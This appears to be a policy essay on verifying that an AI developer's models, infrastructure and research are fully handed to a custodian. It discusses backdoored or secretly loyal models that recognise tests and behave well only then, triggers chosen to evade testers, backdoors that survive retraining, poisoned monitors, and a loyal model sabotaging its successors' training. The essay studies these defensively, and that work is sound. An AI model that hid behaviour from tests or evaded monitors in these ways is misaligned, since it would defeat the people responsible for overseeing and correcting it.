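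A model that can tell when it is being tested can make hidden behaviour much harder to find. Suppose the behaviour would appear in 1% of relevant conversations. If the model can't recognise tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing the behaviour. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the behaviour appears in only 0.1% of tests, and 300 tests have about a 26% chance of exposing it. The custodian would then need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more tests won't expose the behaviour.

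A former owner knows how developers test models and can train its model to pass those tests. It could also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. For example, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten lower-case letters, and trying them all at a billion a day would take almost 390 years.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an investigator on a model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

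The custodian can make tests harder for the model to recognise by mixing them with real requests from the developer's logs and running them on the machines that serve customers. It can also change the date the model sees, in case a hidden behaviour is meant to start after the handover. Another option is to use simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. On sleeper-agent models, these separated normal behaviour from the start of bad behaviour almost perfectly, without using any information about the trigger. But they would detect the bad behaviour only once the trigger had appeared, and it isn't clear that they would work on a model whose trainer had tried to defeat them.

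### Taking over the infrastructure

A custodian would respond much as a company does after intruders have had administrator access to its network. It would first copy the access logs, because later changes could destroy evidence.

The next job is to replace the credentials. Building a new login system on clean machines, issuing new credentials, and making every server reject all others is safer than searching for old accounts and closing them one by one. If a developer has 2,000 passwords, keys and accounts, and the custodian has a 99.9% chance of finding each, the custodian will miss at least one about 86% of the time. The new login system needs to be in place before the custodian issues new credentials, because someone who still controls the old system could read the new passwords as the custodian created them.

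The custodian also has to create its own key for signing software updates and remove the old one from every server's list of trusted keys. Servers accept any update signed with a trusted key, so a former owner with the old key could send them new software. A single key can allow a lot of damage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) mentions that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a key from Microsoft that opened sensitive data on the company's cloud servers.

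New keys don't remove a hidden entrance from the software itself. To look for one, the custodian has to inspect the source code, the human-readable text of the programs, and build them again. Two teams can build the same code on separate machines and compare hashes, which would show whether one team's tools had added something. (If both teams used the same corrupted tools, the hashes would still match.)

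At 200 lines an hour, inspecting five million lines of code would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 people. The custodian could use AI to speed this up, but not the model it has just received, which may have written some of the code. Employees of frontier developers told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their company's code by February 2025.

Firmware is harder to inspect than ordinary software. Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. Harris and Harris warn that many data-centre components come from China and could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. They recommend a new data centre with security designed in from the start, but this would take years to build. If the custodian moved to its own hardware, it would no longer depend on the old owner's firmware,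 but it would still have to trust the chip makers.

Until the new site is ready, the custodian can cut the old site's outside connections. This stops a former owner from logging in remotely or receiving data, even through an undiscovered backdoor. Contractors still needed could work on site under supervision. The custodian should first test the disconnection on a small copy of the system, in case a program shuts everything down when it loses contact with the former owner.

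A completely isolated system also can't serve customers. Once it accepts outside requests, anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can put that trigger in a request or on a web page that the model will read.

When the custodian moves the weights to clean machines, any planted behaviour moves with them. Some file formats for weights can also contain programs that run when a server loads the file, so the custodian should convert the weights to a format that holds only numbers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the hash of the model in use and requiring several people to approve a new one. These measures would catch someone swapping the model later, but they can't show that the approved model was free of planted behaviour.

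### What to do with a suspect model

A custodian that can't rule out hidden behaviour could train the model further. This takes little compute compared with the original training, and some methods have made removal more successful even when the trigger is unknown. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. If the behaviour doesn't appear afterwards, the custodian can't easily tell whether the training removed it or taught the model to hide it.

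The custodian could instead use the model as it is but restrict what it can do. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving such a model narrow tasks in an isolated environment and monitoring its work. The custodian should also keep it away from jobs where a hidden loyalty could do the most damage, such as checking on the old owner or guarding keys. These restrictions could stop dramatic sabotage, but they are less likely to catch slightly biased advice.

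The monitor should come from someone other than the old owner. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work.

The most thorough remedy is to train a new model from scratch, using audited data and the custodian's own random numbers. If the original training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed would need about 145 days to repeat it and could do little else in that time.

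Retraining removes anything the old owner put directly into the weights or the random numbers, but it does not remove poison in the data. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could still succeed by poisoning about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

The old model could also influence its replacement. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its loyalty through such text, even if it looks harmless. One known form of this works only if both models share a base model, so training the replacement from scratch should prevent it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how a loyal model doing AI research could tamper with the training of its successors.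 The custodian would therefore have to exclude the old model's text from the training data and keep the old model out of the development work, which might make the new model less capable.

| Remedy | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Small share of the original compute | Low, because the behaviour may only be hidden |
| Restricted use | Monitoring, and the loss of the most valuable uses | Moderate against obvious sabotage, low against subtle bias |
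| Retraining from audited data | The full training run, plus the audit | High against tampering with the weights, limited by the audit for poisoned data |

### Whether the old weights are still worth having

If the custodian has to train a new model anyway, the weights it received seem nearly worthless, and it could have left them with the old owner and asked only for the chips. This objection to retraining is strongest when the custodian needs the most capable model immediately, for example to defend against attacks by a rival. Spending five months on retraining might then be riskier than using a model that may have a backdoor.

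But a developer hands over its code, data, research records and staff along with the weights, so the custodian can repeat a training run that is known to work. The custodian can then compare the new model with the old one, and a much lower score suggests that something is missing from the data or the code. Taking the weights away from the developer still matters, because it could otherwise keep using them openly.

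A new backdoor could also come in through the data, code or staff. Someone loyal to the old owner could poison the data for the replacement model or suggest a subtle change to the code. The custodian can reduce this risk by having people with no ties to the old owner approve every change, but it has to find people who also understand the work.

Retraining could also conflict with a pause, because the custodian would have to do a frontier training run just when everyone else had stopped. The proposal to train one more generation before the pause would help. If the custodian trained that generation on audited data, it would replace the suspect model and make any secret copies a generation out of date. But the data audit would have to come first, which would delay the pause, and the custodian would have to rely on the suspect model in the meantime or do without one.

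## Research that was never disclosed

A custodian that trains a replacement model relies on the old owner's recipe, and the owner may have left part of it out. The missing part could be a training method, such as a better way of rewarding good answers. It could also be details of the training data, including which documents the owner filtered out, the proportions of code, books and web pages, and the practice problems it wrote for the model.

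Records of failed experiments are valuable too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) says people in industry report that many ideas which work in small experiments do badly in large ones. If, for example, only one promising idea in ten survives a large test, a custodian without the list of failures would need about ten expensive tests to find one useful idea, even though the old owner may already have run them all.

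Some research knowledge was never written down. Experienced staff can often tell early that a training run is going wrong, and they know which setting to change. This is called tacit knowledge, and people who have it may be unable to explain it fully even when they want to help. A custodian mostly acquires it by working alongside them. A MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. This suggests that a custodian could receive every document and still struggle to build the next model.

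### Knowledge that cannot be given back

A training method may fit on a page, so a researcher can still remember it after handing in every notebook, whereas nobody can memorise a trillion model weights. Undisclosed ideas are also hard to detect. Inspectors can use the manufacturer's records to discover that a chip is missing, but they have no similar record of ideas that no outsider has heard of.

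The old owner's staff will remember much of the research they disclose, so a complete transfer can't mean that the old owner keeps nothing. An agreement can at most require the old owner to tell the custodian everything and not use the knowledge elsewhere. Verifiers can look for omissions in the old owner's records and results, but to find secret use they have to look for the people and chips involved.

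### What one secret method could be worth

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range of 1 (no improvement) to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from how strongly extra compute improves a model, which the paper estimates from only three families of Meta's Llama models.

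The value of a method also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Methods can also overlap, so a verifier can't multiply the values of several suspected secrets to get their combined value. Multiplying the savings from one set of improvements predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

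Now suppose a former owner has 30,000 hidden H100s and a secret method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third. For training, the hidden chips can do the work of

30,000 × 3 = 90,000 chips.

If everyone else needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a certain model, the former owner, with its undisclosed research, needs 10²⁶. Its chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would finish in about 96 days instead of 289. They would still draw only about 30 megawatts, so the site would be no easier to find. Even a verifier who knew exactly how many chips were missing would underestimate what the secret project could train by a factor of three.

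This isn't an extreme number of chips. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an international agreement. (The method would not help the chips run a finished model, unless it also made the model cheaper to run.)

The former owner's advantage shrinks as the custodian finds other improvements. If the custodian's methods become *g* times as efficient each year and the former owner makes no further progress, a threefold lead lasts log 3 / log *g* years.

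| Custodian's yearly gain in efficiency | How long a threefold lead lasts |
|---|---|
| None | Indefinitely |
| 2 times | 19 months |
| 3 times | 12 months |
| 6 times | 7 months |
| 50 times | 3 months |

### Repeating the declared recipe

The most direct check is for the custodian to train a model with the declared recipe and compare it with the one the developer delivered. If the custodian's model is clearly worse for the same compute, something is probably missing from the disclosure.

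Ho and colleagues provide a way to estimate how large the shortfall would be. In their model, capability rises by *k* × ln(*F*) when compute is multiplied by *F*, with *k* averaging 0.168. Leaving out a threefold method is like training with a third of the compute, which costs

0.168 × ln 3 ≈ 0.18 units.

The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so the custodian's model would be about four months behind. On the same scale, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are 0.14 units apart. A full-scale repeat should reveal a shortfall of that size, but it can occupy 100,000 chips for months. Small repeats use much less compute, but they could miss a method that helps only in large runs.

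A poor result doesn't prove that the developer withheld anything. The custodian's staff may be less skilled, or the written recipe may omit habits that the old staff never thought to mention. The custodian could ask some of the old staff to supervise a second attempt. If the second attempt succeeds, comparing the two would show what the documents lacked.

Even a successful repeat shows only that the recipe is sufficient to produce the delivered model. A developer would still pass if it withheld a better method that it had recently discovered and was saving for its next model. It would also pass if it withheld its failed experiments, since the finished model doesn't depend on them.

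### Logs and code histories

Software teams normally keep a history of every change to their code, with its author and date. They also log experiments and discuss the results in chat messages and meetings, which leave notes. An inspector can look for gaps in these records. For example, a program may refer to a file that isn't in the archive, or a team of twenty may have recorded no work for six months.

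Scher suggests that a developer could keep a signed ledger of its code, which would make later deletions easier to detect. He also proposes having an AI screen code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what inspectors need to know, so they don't have to read the company's secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI saw all the right files, that nobody could trick it, and that nobody had trained it to overlook something.

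The harder problem is that useful research can need very little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 innovations used in two leading models and found that half could still have happened if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100s. The equivalent limit on total operations is around 10²¹, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform in under four days.

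Workload accounting cannot detect a project this small. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents had 2.6 × 10²⁶ unexplained operations in a year, enough for 260,000 such projects. An employee could also run the experiments on rented chips and leave no trace in the company's logs. Tests of whether an idea still works at scale are easier to find, so logs are better evidence about methods the developer has already tried in large training runs.

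### Following researchers and results

A secret method is most useful to people who know how to apply it, and there are few of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full text of MIRI's draft agreement, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. A verifier could track where several hundred people work. If thirty members of one training team joined an obscure firm with no products, the verifier would have reason to investigate and to interview them.

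The draft's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. By giving them work and keeping in touch with them, it made recruitment by a secret programme less tempting. A custodian could do the same by employing the old staff. But job records don't show what someone does outside work, and researchers will matter less as AI takes over more of their work. Scher points out that once AI can do most AI research, a secret project will need only compute.

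The verifier can also ask whether a developer's results fit its declared effort. A company should have to explain itself if it spent heavily on experiments for two years but declares only minor findings, or if its new model is much better than its declared compute and methods would suggest. But nobody knows what a normal return on research is. Estimates of yearly progress range from 1 to 50 times, so an undisclosed method that gives a threefold improvement could easily go unnoticed.

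A sudden acceleration may be easier to detect. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases with no acceleration. Assuming the test catches 90% of real accelerations and the verifier initially thinks one is 20% likely, an alarm would raise that probability to only about 37%. The verifier also needs access to the models to test them, which a secret project would not provide.

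### Restricting the research

MIRI's draft would deal with secret methods by stopping most of the research that produces and uses them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, argue that limits on chips can't last otherwise. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks just as fast. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would then have to fall below one chip within three years, and governments would end up monitoring ordinary computers.

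The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the limits on compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside former AI companies.

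A treaty cannot forbid people to remember a method, but this one would make using it risky. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations would have to submit the code, and inspectors would compare it with a list of approved techniques. A former owner would therefore reveal its secret method by using it on a monitored cluster, but could still use it on hidden chips without submitting anything.

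The main objection is that such a system would be very intrusive and might still not work. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, sting operations and secure workplaces where personal phones are banned. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could end up in control of the superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards.

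Enforcement is uncertain because MIRI has not settled on a precise definition of restricted research. The legal basis for restricting research is also unsettled in the United States, where nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates free speech. Scher expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. The remaining effort could still include a state programme that already had the best methods.

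### Opening the research to everyone

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach. Its plan would slow AI down and force AI companies to be more open, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Under what the project calls total research transparency, outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers can see, including training code and experimental results, and could run their own experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

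Requiring researchers to publish every experiment would make withheld research easier to recognise. An unpublished experiment on a known cluster would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether the work was dangerous. The 1946 plan for atomic energy treated an unauthorised mine the same way. Rival companies could also study the published record, and they are the most likely to notice that a result doesn't follow from the methods described.

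A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how much outsiders miss today. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and had recently helped question AI companies about their risks. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A custodian that relied on a questionnaire would have the same problem, because it could ask only about methods it already suspected.

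Under total transparency, companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author supports total transparency but expects governments to settle for something weaker, based on outside auditors.

The more serious objection is that openness would give dangerous methods to everyone, including anyone with hidden chips. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years 30,000 hidden chips could do as much as 270,000 using today's methods, even if their owner discovered nothing. In an online discussion of the plan, one critic feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, as governments do for nuclear weapons.

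A member of the AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments could reduce the drawbacks. Since the plan holds back new algorithms, there would also be fewer to publish. Rodriguez and Cox repeat the team's argument that a covert project couldn't keep up with the open ones. But a covert project that lagged behind could still become capable of serious harm.

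Open publication therefore suits a handover better if the custodian intends to keep improving its models, because public research would soon surpass an old secret method. During a long pause, the case for restricting research is stronger, because publishing new methods would mostly help people who were breaking the rules. Under either policy, the archive would lack any method that someone discovered before the agreement and never recorded, and the verifier would probably learn of it only from someone who knew about it.

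## Informants and interviews with staff

Inspectors have little to find when a method is withheld or the weights are secretly copied, but somebody knows about it. An engineer made the copy, a manager probably ordered it, and an administrator may have noticed. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for violations of arms agreements "in people, not in places".

### Inspection by the people

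Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, estimated in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a large country and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Thousands of people would have to take part, and a single defector could reveal the programme.

He called his proposal "inspection by the people". A treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would explain on radio and television what suspicious work looked like. People could report by post. To check that nobody was intercepting the letters, inspectors would mail a constant stream of test letters from all over the country. Anyone who reported would automatically get the inspectorate's protection, which could include help moving abroad.

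The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to add asylum for informants and their families to the scheme. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1960 that he would sign such a proposal at any time, according to a newspaper report quoted by Portnoy (1971) in *Arms Control Procedure*.

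Interest in the idea faded along with hopes of general disarmament, until the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived it after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each member to make reporting violations both a right and a duty under its own law. Telling the inspectorate about a secret weapon would then no longer be treason. Supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023).

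Private analysts now do some of this work from outside, using satellite images and public records. They are mostly in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that already worry the governments there. They might find an undeclared data centre, but they cannot detect a copied file.

### What people said they would do

In March 1958 pollsters in six countries asked people about Melman's idea. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

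| Country | Set up a world inspectorate | Make reporting a duty | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Scientists and engineers, who would be the most likely to know of a violation, were also the most willing to report one. Rotblat reports that 84% of them were willing, compared with 69% of everyone else.

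These answers probably overstate what people would do. The last question asked about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons, and Portnoy notes that it is unclear how many people took this to include their own government. Reporting the state is much harder than reporting a criminal. Melman didn't expect everyone to act as they had promised, but thought half of them would be plenty. The pollsters had no comparable data from the Soviet Union, and Melman doubted that answers from there would show much about how people would behave.

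Melman's project also asked three teams of technically trained people to plan ways of cheating. They found that complex weapons would be very hard to produce secretly, even with ingenious methods. One team concluded that the best chance of cheating was to hide weapons while the agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. That team also described weapons that as few as six people could operate.

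That plan resembles the easiest way to cheat in a handover of AI, which is to copy the weights before the verifier arrives.

### Who would know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff. How many people know that a transfer is incomplete depends on what the old owner has kept.

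| Kept back | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Whoever copied it, whoever gave the order, perhaps an administrator |
| Undeclared chips | Suppliers, builders, guards, maintenance, finance and procurement staff, and the people using the chips |
| Research | The team that developed or used the method, and its managers |
| Hidden access | A few administrators, security engineers or contractors |

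Informants and interviews are probably most useful for finding withheld research. Dozens of people may know a training technique used in a large run, and inspectors would have trouble finding it any other way. A copy of a model on a drive in a safe is harder to find through staff, because perhaps three people know about it. More people will know if the owner starts using the copy, since someone has to obtain chips, run the model and use its answers.

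### The arithmetic of secrets

If each of *n* insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and insiders' decisions are not really independent, which mostly helps the cheater.

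A careful manager would staff a secret project with the most loyal employees. If each of 20 people has only a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 2%, compared with 18% for 20 ordinary employees. Fear can also make people in a large group less likely to report. If 200 people each have a 0.1% chance because they expect prison, the chance that at least one reports is also 18%.

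People also influence each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the organisation is so loyal or so frightened that nobody will talk, and an even chance that each insider has a 2% chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 200 insiders is now 49%. Adding more insiders would barely raise that chance, because in half the cases none of them would speak. Melman pointed to secret arms work in Weimar Germany and in Palestine, which had relied on strong ideological commitment among large parts of the population. He also thought a government that ruled by terror could keep even resentful people quiet.

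The longer cheaters have to keep a secret, the more likely someone is to report it. If the 1% chance of reporting is per person per year, 20 people keeping a secret for ten years are as likely to produce a report as 200 people keeping it for one year. This helps the verifier most in a long pause, because without a pause the copy may be out of date before anyone talks.

The number of insiders also affects how much a verifier can learn from silence. If the initial suspicion is 20%, hearing nothing from 200 independent insiders lowers it to about 3%, while hearing nothing from the 20 loyal ones lowers it only to 19.7%.

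### Designing a safe channel

Portnoy listed four conditions for popular reporting. People must be willing to report, have a secure way to do so, and be able to recognise a violation, and the authority must be able to check what they say. Baker and colleagues describe a programme for AI that addresses all four.

The verifier would interview staff throughout the supply chain as well as the developer's own. Since a chipmaker or cloud company can have around 100,000 employees, the verifier would concentrate on those in the most relevant jobs. It could check the developer's list of names against publications and social media, and ask people questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. If the developer sent impostors, any of them could report the deception.

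Encrypted messages may not be safe, because a state can put a camera in someone's office or tamper with their computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer periodically send employees in the relevant jobs to a building the verifier has secured. They would go whether or not they had anything to report, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so the visits wouldn't reveal who was an informant. People under less surveillance could still use anonymous internet services.

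An employee may know something important without realising it. For instance, an engineer who worked on six training runs has no reason to be suspicious unless she learns that her employer declared five. The programme would therefore let her use a supervised computer to read the declarations about her own work. Representatives of the company and the verifier would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take only a hash of the text, to confirm that she was reading the same declaration the company had submitted elsewhere.

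Both sides would agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. She could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over weights, data or code. The company could ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets.

Rewards for informants have worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 case in which three people exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The company settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations, so that nobody profits from inventing one.

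Protecting an informant from her own state is harder than paying her. Baker and colleagues mention asylum or refugee status, but Portnoy doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or guarantee the right to leave, against the wishes of a hostile government. The verifier could offer to move her whole family before it acts on a report. It could also wait until it has a second source, so that the government can't work out who talked.

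### Interviewing the staff

Interviews with staff may reveal a violation by accident, even if nobody chooses to inform. Inspectors can make this more likely by interviewing people separately and asking each of them the same concrete questions, such as who started the last large training run, where the team stored its checkpoints, and who could download them. People who have agreed on a false story usually prepare for the obvious questions, but may contradict each other on minor ones.

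Inspectors can compare what staff say in interviews with the records. If a researcher remembers working through March on a project with no logs after January, either she is mistaken or some logs are missing. Honest people forget, so one mismatch is a reason to ask more questions, not a finding. If a dozen people give answers in identical wording, they may have been coached.

Witnesses who are afraid may refuse to speak privately, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, inside or outside the country. Two months later Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Council that the inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring office. Blix thought they might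 want proof that they had said nothing forbidden.

Refusals like these don't show that a state is hiding weapons, and Iraq turned out to have almost none left. An innocent scientist in a dictatorship has much the same reason as a guilty one to want a witness. Moving the interview abroad removes the official from the room, but it doesn't help someone whose parents or children are still at home.

An earlier Iraqi case shows that one insider's defection can lead to major disclosures even before anyone has assessed his testimony. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes, and in August 1995 he fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, and quickly admitted to a much larger biological weapons programme than it had declared. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents.

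Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was largely true. That claim did much less to change minds, partly because inspectors could not confirm it with documents. He returned to Iraq the following February after promises of a pardon and was killed within days, which probably discouraged other potential informants.

### Lie detectors

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but nobody has one. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as pulse and sweating, and a frightened honest person can show the same signs as a liar. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

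Even a fairly good lie detector would flag mostly innocent people. If 5 of 300 employees are hiding something, a test that catches 80% of liars but also flags 10% of honest people would flag 4 liars and about 30 honest employees. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

### What the law protects

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to their own country's authorities. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistleblowers in May 2025. Baker and colleagues cite press coverage of leading AI companies suppressing whistleblowers.

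The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to those who report breaches of its own rules. The directive does not override national rules on classified information. In China, people can report various offences to domestic regulators, sometimes for a reward, but giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation is a serious crime.

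These laws suit a company's handover to its own government, because the authority that receives the report is also the verifier. They offer much less to someone who reports her government to an international custodian. In 1971 Portnoy noted that both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe penalties for revealing national security information. A treaty would need something like Rotblat's clause, and each country would have to change its secrecy laws early enough before the handover for people to learn that reporting was legal.

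### Evaluators inside the company

Verifiers can also place their own staff at a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded outside evaluators. An evaluator who had spent a year at a company before a handover could be a valuable witness, since she would know which models it had trained and which teams had worked on them.

How useful she is depends on what she is allowed to see. If she only tests finished models, she can help show that the delivered model is the real one, but she will know nothing about copies. To help check that the transfer is complete, she would need the list of training runs, including those for unreleased models, the chip allocations, and the logs of who had read the weights. She would also need to be free to talk to staff alone and to report without the company's approval. Otherwise she would be in much the same position as the outsiders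 who had to submit their questions to AI companies in advance.

Both pledges are voluntary. In a treaty, the verifier would have to choose the evaluators and rotate them, because someone who spends years among the same colleagues may come to trust them too much. Even then, a company could hide a project from a few evaluators more easily than from its own engineers.

### False reports

Some reports will be mistaken and others malicious. If 1% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies sent a mistaken report each year, the verifier would have 50 to check, which is manageable. A deliberate flood of false reports is more worrying. Rotblat warned that a government planning a violation might send in hoaxes to discredit the whole system.

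Portnoy looked at how the European Commission on Human Rights handled complaints from individuals. It had received over 4,600 since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without having to ask the accused government for comments. For arms control, he suggested first comparing each report with intelligence from other sources, then asking the accused state to explain, and imposing sanctions only if it could not or would not.

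Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, whereas Baker and colleagues would allow them. For AI, it makes sense to judge an anonymous report by whether anyone can check it. The address of a hidden data centre is useful whoever sends it, unlike a bare claim that a copy of the model exists somewhere.

The case of the Iraqi informant known as Curveball shows the risk of skipping that step. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for war in 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and he later admitted that he had lied.

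### Spying under cover of interviews

A state may fear that interviewers will ask about matters outside the treaty. This fear has some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks involve a much more severe trade-off between transparency and security than checks built into hardware. Engineers can design a device to release only a yes or a no, but a researcher interviewed by a foreign official could reveal a great deal that has nothing to do with compliance. Agreed questions and a neutral interviewer would reduce this risk. The risk is also smaller in a complete transfer than in an ordinary treaty, because the custodian is supposed to receive the research anyway, while a rival state's inspectors are not.

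### Small, loyal teams

Informants are least likely to expose a plan that needs only a few people. Portnoy conceded that a small group of scientists and politicians might evade a ban on all nuclear weapons by building three or four suitcase-sized bombs. Keeping a copy of the weights takes even fewer people. Baker and colleagues accept that enough secrecy and loyalty could defeat their programme.

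The fear of informants still limits what such a group can do. A leader who expects someone to talk has to turn away useful people and can't easily order chips, build a data centre or recruit researchers. Three people can guard a drive for years, but they would struggle to use it to build a programme that keeps up with the frontier.

Automation may weaken this constraint, because a secret programme that relies on AI for its research will employ fewer people who could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater would then need people to remove that training, and each of them could become an informant. But removing it might take only one or two trusted human engineers.

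## How much confidence is enough

A small, loyal team could keep a copy of a model for years without anyone revealing it, so a verifier can never be certain that a transfer is complete. Arms controllers stopped expecting certainty decades ago. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained in a paper on missile talks that American experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could have. They spoke of "adequacy" instead and graded their confidence in it on a five-step scale from high to very low.

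Negotiators should agree on the standard before verification starts. In *"Final and Fully Verifiable" Denuclearization*, Spoehr (2019) points out that "final" and "fully verifiable" have meant something different in every recorded case of nuclear disarmament, depending on which countries defined them.

### Adequate and effective verification

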